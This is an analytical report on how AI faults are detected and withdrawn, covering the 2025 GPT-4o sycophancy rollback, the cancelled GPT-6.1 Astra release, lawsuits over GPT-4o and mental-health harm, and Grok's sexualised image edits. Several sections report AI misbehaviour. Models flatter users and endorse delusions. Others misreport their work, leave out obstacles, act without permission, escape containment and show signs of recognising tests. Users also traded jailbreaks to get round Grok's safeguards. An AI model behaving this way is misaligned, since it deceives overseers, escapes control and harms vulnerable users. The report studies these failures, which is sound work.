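For a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, the number of machines in the trial, *n*, has to be about 3/*p*, where *p* is the share of machines the fault affects. A fault that hits half of all machines within minutes will almost certainly appear among the first ten. Detecting one that hits one car in a thousand takes about 3,000 cars, and the company must also connect a single bad report with the update. The trial also has to last as long as the fault takes to appear, which for Takata's propellant would have been about ten years.

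Waymo's fault was rarer. Its fleet of 3,067 cars received twelve citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, a trial with 1% of the fleet, about 31 cars, would have produced an average of 0.12 citations in the same time, and most such trials would have produced none. Waymo's record is consistent with this, since its August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September and the first known violation came a week later. Developers who test a new chatbot model on a small group of users can miss rare faults for the same reason, and harmful answers are harder to notice because they seldom set off an alert or stop the system.

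## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Yet the fault was common enough that even a small trial should have contained plenty of examples.

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the fault. A fuller account that OpenAI published on 2 May gives this timeline:

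| April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Finished the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 | Saw that the model was not behaving as intended; changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 | Finished the rollback, after about 24 hours |

The recognition delay was about three days, the decision delay less than a day and the remedy delay about a day. If the release and the rollback each went at a steady pace, the update was in use for the equivalent of four days at full deployment. An instant rollback on Monday would have shortened this by only half a day. For 500 million weekly users, four days amounts to 2 billion person-days of exposure, or about 5.5 million person-years. The true figure is lower, because many weekly users don't open ChatGPT every day.

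The change on Sunday night was quick because engineers can rewrite a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, without changing the model. But Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that system prompts are too blunt to teach a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully (VentureBeat, 2025).

Replacing the model takes longer. A popular chatbot runs as many copies of a model on many servers, and to restore an earlier version, engineers have to load the old parameters onto those servers and move the traffic across. If they take too many servers out of service at once, the rest may not cope with the demand. OpenAI took about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It could start before it understood what had gone wrong because it still had the earlier version, whereas Takata's customers had to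 wait while engineers designed new inflators.

### How ratings encouraged flattery

OpenAI trains a chatbot model in stages. The model first learns from a huge body of text, then from examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

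The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, despite collecting them for a couple of years. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer, but people also tend to reward agreement, and a rating given straight after reading cannot reflect how the advice turns out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to make their answers look better without improving them.

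OpenAI blamed both the ratings and other changes in the update, which affected how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

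An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

candid answer = 0.9 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w*

flattering answer = 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*.

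The flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above about 0.43. Suppose three changes each shift 0.15 of the weight from the main signal to the ratings. The candid answer still scores higher after one or two changes, but after all three, *w* is 0.45 and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could stop a release, but they mostly covered ways a malicious user could do harm, whereas here the user might mean well and be the one harmed.

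None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The remaining check was an A/B test with real users. OpenAI gave a small group the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. The test repeated the mistake made in training by measuring whether people liked the answers, since a flattering model is good at producing answers people like.

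A bigger trial would not have helped. Suppose that 52% of users prefer the flattering version when they see both. In a trial with 100 comparisons, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points, so a result of 52% could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 comparisons, chance moves it by only about half a point, so the same result would be strong evidence of a real preference. The larger trial would therefore have given OpenAI stronger grounds for releasing the faulty model. A staged rollout would catch sycophancy only if someone had decided in advance to count flattery as a failure.

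The only warning came from experienced staff, who chat with each new model before release to get a feel for it. Some of them thought this one seemed slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and the A/B test over these testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. A feeling that a model is slightly off is weak evidence, and a company that stopped every release because of such a feeling would also stop many good ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days to work out what was bothering the testers and write a test for it. The update wasn't urgent, and people already had a working version of GPT-4o.

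### Why users noticed within days

Users of Reddit and X soon posted screenshots. In one, ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. A third pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

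Some of these people were testing the model, so the screenshots are evidence of what it would do rather than of injuries. That was enough to decide on a rollback. A screenshot of ChatGPT endorsing a delusion shows the fault directly, whereas the extra heart attacks from Vioxx showed up only in statistics. It is much harder to determine whether GPT-4o damaged anyone's mental health while it was available.

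The speed of the rollout also made the change easier to notice. It reached a very large number of people within two days, and many of them used ChatGPT often enough to remember how it had answered the week before. They noticed the difference even though OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, had not announced it in advance and had said little about it in its release notes.

The same fault might have lasted much longer if it had been subtler or developed more gradually. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the flattery had grown a little with each one, a comparison with the previous week would not have looked alarming. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, argued that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and expected later models to flatter in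 ways that are harder to detect. Users who like a model's answers also have little reason to complain, and Jang acknowledged that some had enjoyed the new personality.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a release. Until then, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. It said it would block a launch based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them.

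In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. The model was due in October in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The *Wall Street Journal* had first reported the decision earlier that day.

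*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations. It was not always truthful about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. These faults matter more in a model that operates a computer on someone's behalf than in one that only holds conversations.

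They would also have been harder for users to notice than flattery. Anyone can recognize a fawning answer by reading it, but if a model falsely says it has checked a file, the user finds out only by checking the file, which is the work they wanted to avoid. Users could easily have taken longer than three days to recognize the fault, so finding it before release was more important.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Pearl (2026) noted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Users therefore lost a little through the cancellation, but GPT-6 Astra was still available.

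Cancelling the release meant the public was never exposed to GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could not remove the risk from models that a developer runs internally. Since July, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools. Jain said development has to be safe inside the company as well as when a model reaches users.

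Those incidents also make it hard to attribute the decision to the 2025 promise. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny, and the leaders of its rival Anthropic had just called for companies to slow down, a call that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported. The case was also easier than the one in April 2025, because this time the tests came out badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the predecessor, already had sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, whereas in 2025 there had been no release test for sycophancy. GPT-6.1 Astra did not test the harder part of the promise, which was to stop a launch when the numbers look good and only the testers are uneasy.

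The cancellation also did not settle how much deception OpenAI will accept. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company might still release the model later. Instead it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra partly over dishonest reporting. According to the system card's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This lapse may have been milder than GPT-6.1 Astra's, but OpenAI gave no scores for comparison when it publicly explained the cancellation.

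GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents on his blog, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a developer can approve it in good faith and miss a fault that users then discover.

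## GPT-4o's suspected mental health harms, 2024 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back one update to GPT-4o, but the model stayed in ChatGPT for another nine and a half months. The restored version was also sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on reports in the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. By early 2026 doctors had linked the model to psychotic delusions, and several families had sued OpenAI over suicides.

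It is still unsettled whether GPT-4o caused these harms. What OpenAI did with the model is easier to date:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | OpenAI replaces it with GPT-5, then restores it within days for paying users |
| October 2025 | Chief executive Sam Altman promises to keep it for paying adults |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement |
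| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT, except for some business and education customers |
| 3 April 2026 | Those customers lose it too |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for the original version offered to developers |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the last two text versions |

Most ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice. Organisations that had built GPT-4o into custom versions of ChatGPT kept it until April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers use the model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The October date comes from *Deprecation notice* (2026), a company e-mail that a developer reposted on OpenAI's forum, and the January date comes from OpenAI's current list of retirements.

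If the last shutdown goes ahead, it will come 350 days after the announcement, a long remedy delay for a hosted model. Businesses need time to test a replacement, but continued access also let users attached to GPT-4o get around its retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some were using the API to build their own versions in February.

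### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, brought the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety.

OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still do harm in other messages. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that someone would have died without using the chatbot, but they may also make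 that person more vulnerable to harm from it.

The family of Austin Gordon, who was 40, sued OpenAI in January 2026. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes transcripts from the suit. Gordon had become deeply attached to GPT-4o and stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it. When GPT-4o returned, he told it he was relieved, and it replied that GPT-5 didn't love him the way it did. He later killed himself. If GPT-4o caused his death, as his family alleges, OpenAI exposed him to that danger again by bringing the model back.

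Another suit concerns a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case over two such deaths, reasoning that the parallel state cases would not resolve every claim.

Most of the other private suits are in California state courts. On 30 January 2026, the day after OpenAI announced the retirement, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 of them to proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco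 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Neither ruling decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

The coordinated cases no longer all arise from GPT-4o, although *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, describes them that way. The boy in the Lebanese family's suit died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. Retiring GPT-4o did not end the allegations against its successors, whatever the court decides in that case.

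The families mostly rely on product liability law, which sets stricter standards than the law for services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The distinction between products and services, which also makes "recall" an awkward word for chatbots, could decide who pays in these cases.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to build dependence. A state might win on misleading safety claims without proving what caused any particular death.

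### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what percentage of users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column below multiplies OpenAI's percentages by the 800 million weekly users Altman had claimed earlier that month, a figure reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
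|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) outlines the method. The company defined each kind of conversation in detail, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations in real traffic. It warned that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms.

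When signs are this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make up much of the total. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.04% of users correctly and about 0.03% wrongly. The total would match OpenAI's 0.07%, but more than 40% of the flags would be false alarms.

The estimates also don't measure ChatGPT's effect on users, because they count people who show signs of distress, including those who were ill before they used it and those it may have helped. They cover ChatGPT as a whole rather than GPT-4o alone, and by October GPT-5 was the default model.

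In the same work, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from different models in difficult mental health conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance.

OpenAI chose the experts and wrote the definitions, and the experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. They rated only text, so the results don't measure how many people GPT-4o injured. But the differences are large and in the same direction on all three subjects, which is good evidence that OpenAI had a safer model available by October 2025.

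### What doctors have reported

Some doctors use the term "AI-associated psychosis" for delusions that begin or worsen while a person is using a chatbot. It is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence cannot establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already taking medication for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot probably did not start his illness but could have made it harder to treat. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

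*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who arrived at an emergency department with delusions of grandeur after a week of cold symptoms and sleeplessness. When her parents took away her phone, they found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including some replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The timing is consistent with the chatbot having contributed to her delusions, but she also had a fever and had not slept. Her doctors might never have considered the chatbot if her parents had not looked at the phone.

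Larger collections have a different weakness. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental health harm that people believed a chatbot had contributed to. The accounts came from people who chose to submit them, and the researchers did not try to estimate how common such harm is or what caused it. The Decoder reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has gathered roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for much of this period, so it would appear in many reports even if it were no worse than its rivals.

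The evidence of benefit is also anecdotal. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills. Neither the 300 cases nor the testimonials can show whether the model harmed more people than it helped.

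In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that the danger comes from a combination of vulnerable users, intensive use and chatbot features such as sycophancy. If so, most users would be unharmed while a small group faced a much higher risk, a pattern that is especially hard to find in population statistics.

### Why extra suicides would not stand out

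Suppose that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. Among 800 million users, the expected number of suicides would be

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The real figure depends on users' ages and countries, but it would still be in the tens of thousands. A newspaper could therefore find many people who used ChatGPT shortly before their deaths, whether or not it had harmed them.

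If the chatbot doubled the suicide risk for 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, about 72 of whom would have died by suicide anyway, it would add another 72 deaths and raise the total among all users to 72,072. Chance alone typically moves a total of this size by about 268 (the square root of 72,000), nearly four times the added deaths. A slight error in the background rate would matter even more, because a true rate of 9.1 per 100,000 instead of 9 would mean 800 more expected deaths even if the chatbot had no effect.

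Within the group of 800,000, the doubling would be obvious. Investigators would expect about 72 deaths, give or take eight or nine, and find 144. But they would need to know which users were in the group and which had died. OpenAI has the conversations, but the deaths happen off its platform. A user whose account goes inactive may have died or switched to another chatbot. A coroner knows about the death but may never see the chats.

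Even with both sets of records, investigators would need a suitable comparison group. People who confide in a chatbot every night may already be lonelier or more troubled than other users. If their risk was already twice the average, there would be 144 deaths in the group even if the model had harmed no one. Researchers could compare patients on Vioxx with similar patients on another painkiller. But people who resemble heavy ChatGPT users and have never used a chatbot are harder to find, and a rival chatbot may have the same fault.

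A trial that randomly assigned people to a chatbot would make the groups comparable, but suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size to measure. Among 1,000 volunteers, the expected number of suicides is 0.09 a year, or one every 11 years. The trial would have to measure something more common, such as loneliness, sleep or delusional beliefs.

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o for everyone and then restored it only to subscribers. This created a rough experiment, because researchers with access to the records could compare how the two groups fared afterwards. The period when nobody had the model is too short to be of much use, since even 800,000 people would have only one or two suicides in an average week. The following six months would provide more data. But subscribers probably differ from other users, and losing the model may itself have caused distress.

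### Why OpenAI kept the model until February

OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and newer models offered the warmth and help with creative work that its admirers had asked for. The announcement did not mention lawsuits or harm caused by the model.

Usage was a plausible reason for retiring GPT-4o. When Altman restored the model in August, he said OpenAI would watch how many people used it to decide when to retire it. But the 0.1% figure is a poor measure of demand, because by then only paying customers could choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The number of people it represents also depends on the user total. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users and got 100,000, while Harrison Dupré applied it to 800 million weekly users and got hundreds of thousands.

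According to The Decoder, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings. They said they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer models. The two explanations are compatible, since low usage makes it easier to retire a model that raises concerns about harm. But low usage does not mean low risk for the remaining users, who may be the most exposed if attachment is part of the danger.

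The length of the decision delay depends on what counts as good evidence. The bad update of April 2025 showed that GPT-4o could endorse delusions, and counting from its rollback gives a delay of nine months. That starting date seems too early, because OpenAI could reasonably have thought the rollback had dealt with the worst of the problem. October 2025 is a fairer date, because by the end of that month OpenAI had the clinicians' comparison with GPT-5 and Altman had said publicly that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". Counted from then, the decision delay was about three months. The recognition delay, counted from the model's release, was at most 17 months.

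Requiring proof that GPT-4o caused injuries is too strict a standard for a chatbot with a safer replacement. Doctors stopped implanting Medtronic's fragile heart leads without waiting to learn how many patients would die, because an older lead was available. If such proof were required for GPT-4o, the recognition delay would not have ended.

By October, OpenAI was already rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which may have protected some people who still used GPT-4o. Rerouting works only when the system classifies a conversation as sensitive, so it could miss a delusion that sounded like an ordinary story or a business plan. OpenAI had also decided to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests.

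### Attachment made removal costly

OpenAI had tried to remove GPT-4o six months earlier, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found GPT-5 colder, and their protests persuaded the company to restore GPT-4o within days. In October, questions about GPT-4o dominated a live session with Altman. By February 2026, more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, including one that called for Altman to be retired instead of the model.

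The protests are a poor guide to whether the model was good for people. OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers, and the updated model often mirrored and encouraged whoever was talking to it. This made people fond of it but also made it more likely to go along with a delusion. The suspected defect may have created some of the users' dependence on GPT-4o, whereas a patient's need for a ventilator does not come from a defect in the machine.

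Losing GPT-4o can still cause real distress. Johnson compared it to losing a friend or another close connection. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England who had a GPT-4o companion, feared that the shutdown might lead to suicides.

The effect of removing GPT-4o depends heavily on whether the model was doing harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800,000 attached users would normally have six suicides a month, and GPT-4o raises this to 12. If suddenly losing the model triples the normal risk for one month, there will be 18 suicides that month, six more than if the model had stayed. Each later month will have six fewer, so removal will have offset the extra deaths by the end of the second month and will save lives after that. But if GPT-4o had been reducing suicides to three a month, removal would lead to more deaths in every month that followed.

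Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but a developer can try to make the loss less abrupt. In August, users lost GPT-4o as soon as its replacement arrived. Before its second attempt to withdraw the model, OpenAI added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to its newer models and gave users two weeks' notice. Many users were still upset, but this time the company did not bring GPT-4o back to ChatGPT.

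Some supporters are still campaigning for GPT-4o. A Chinese article, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI release it as an open-weight model. That would spare attached users another loss, but OpenAI could no longer switch the model off if the evidence of harm became stronger.

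## Grok's image tool and downloadable models: what remains after a switch-off

On 29 December 2025 the social media platform X let its users alter photographs by asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many asked it to undress the people pictured. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and restricted it further on 14 January, according to Newswav. Neither step could remove the images already made. Unlike patients, who could avoid the painkiller Vioxx, the people in these images could not have protected themselves by avoiding Grok, which they may never have used.

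### Three million images in eleven days

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that the Grok account posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. Applied to all the images, that share gives about 3 million. The sexualised person appeared to be a child in 101 of the sampled images, which gives about 23,000 such images in total.

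The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the first figure. It affects the second more, because a count of 101 typically varies by about 10. Allowing for chance, the second figure could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Misclassification could move both figures further, since software and people can disagree about what is sexualised or how old someone looks.

CCDH did not examine the prompts or check whether anyone had consented. Some images may show invented people, or adults who asked for an edit of their own picture, and one person may appear in many images. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of victims is unknown. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because CCDH's figure is a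 central estimate, so the true number could be lower, and whether an image is illegal depends on more than how old the person looks.

A separate analysis in The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) supports the general scale. It found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million images posted in nine days. CCDH's figure for women alone was just under 2 million, and its total of 3 million also includes men and children.

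### Eleven days from recognition to restriction

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the editing feature |
| 3 January 2026 | News organisations report mass use of it to undress women and children |
| 5 January | Researchers publish a first count; the British regulator contacts X |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users |
| 12 January | The British regulator opens an investigation |
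| 14 January | X restricts edits that undress real people |

Recognizing the problem took at most five days. The images were public, and nobody needed a background rate to see what was wrong with them. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January the Grok account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot writes that account's posts, so this is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew, but the press coverage was hard to miss.

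Two days later, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported finding people in minimal clothing in 53% of the more than 20,000 images analysed, and someone who looked 18 or younger in 2%. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X the same day and gave it until 9 January to reply, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

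The decision delay, counted from 3 January, was six days until the paywall and eleven until X restricted edits that undressed people. The remedy delay was negligible by comparison. X could have turned off all photo editing on 3 January while engineers worked on a narrower fix, much as Waymo kept its taxis off freeways after they misjudged construction zones. Users would have lost a tool that was less than a week old, so X's delay is harder to defend than that of Philips, whose patients needed their breathing machines.

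At CCDH's average rate of about 273,000 sexualised images a day, users produced about 1.6 million of the 3 million during the six-day delay from 3 to 8 January. The true number is probably higher, because the newspaper's nine-day total was nearly as high as CCDH's eleven-day total, which suggests that users produced fewer images in the first days.

After the paywall of 9 January, fewer people could use the feature on X, but it could still undress people in images. Futurism reported that paying users could still make such images and that Grok's website produced them for free. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images. Virginia, which later sued, alleges that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed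 consumers* (2026).

xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports. Sixteen days from launch to restriction is indeed prompt by the standards of airbags or heart leads. But a request to undress someone in a photograph is an obvious thing to test before launch, and according to Virginia most major developers already had safeguards against it. Virginia also alleges that Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content. No court has ruled on these claims.

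### Images that outlast the feature

Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures of 14 January, but they covered the Grok account on X. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and that the company was slow to respond. Citing Reuters, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes tests in which Grok made sexualised images even after users said the subjects did not consent. As with Waymo's school-bus repair, a fix that reaches every user at once may leave part of the fault in place.

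Even a perfect fix would have stopped only new images. On 15 January, the day after the restriction, CCDH rechecked the 101 sampled images of apparent children and found 29% still publicly accessible on X. If the sample is typical, nearly 7,000 such images were still accessible. In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit material (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

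X can delete the images on its own servers, which makes them easier to deal with than a faulty lead inside a patient's heart, but not the copies people have already saved. If viewers saved only one image in a hundred, 30,000 of the 3 million would be on phones and computers that X cannot reach, and any of them could reappear on another site.

Platforms can catch some of these images with hash matching, in which software stores a short digital fingerprint of each known image and checks new uploads against the list. This works only on sites that use the list, and only for images that someone has found and added. Cropping or editing an image can also prevent a match. Hash matching prevents some of the spread, but a victim cannot know whether every copy is gone.

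### Regulators, eleven months later

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January. The British and European investigations have taken much longer.

Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and had not reached a provisional decision by its update of 14 October, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before it can make a final decision. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could sometimes open pornography on X. The company fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content.

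The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found no mention of Grok in any of the three annual reports X had produced. If a company can leave an integrated chatbot out of its risk report, the report will not give regulators early warning of what the chatbot does.

Some of the cases seek permanent changes. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July to order lasting safeguards in Grok. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking a court order against further violations and $2,500 for each wilful violation.

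On 2 December an EU ban took effect on AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against making intimate images of people without consent, or images of child abuse. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still reachable in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the law, but authorities face a harder job with these sites than with Grok, because a developer cannot cut off access for an operator who runs a downloaded model.

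### Two models taken off the shelf

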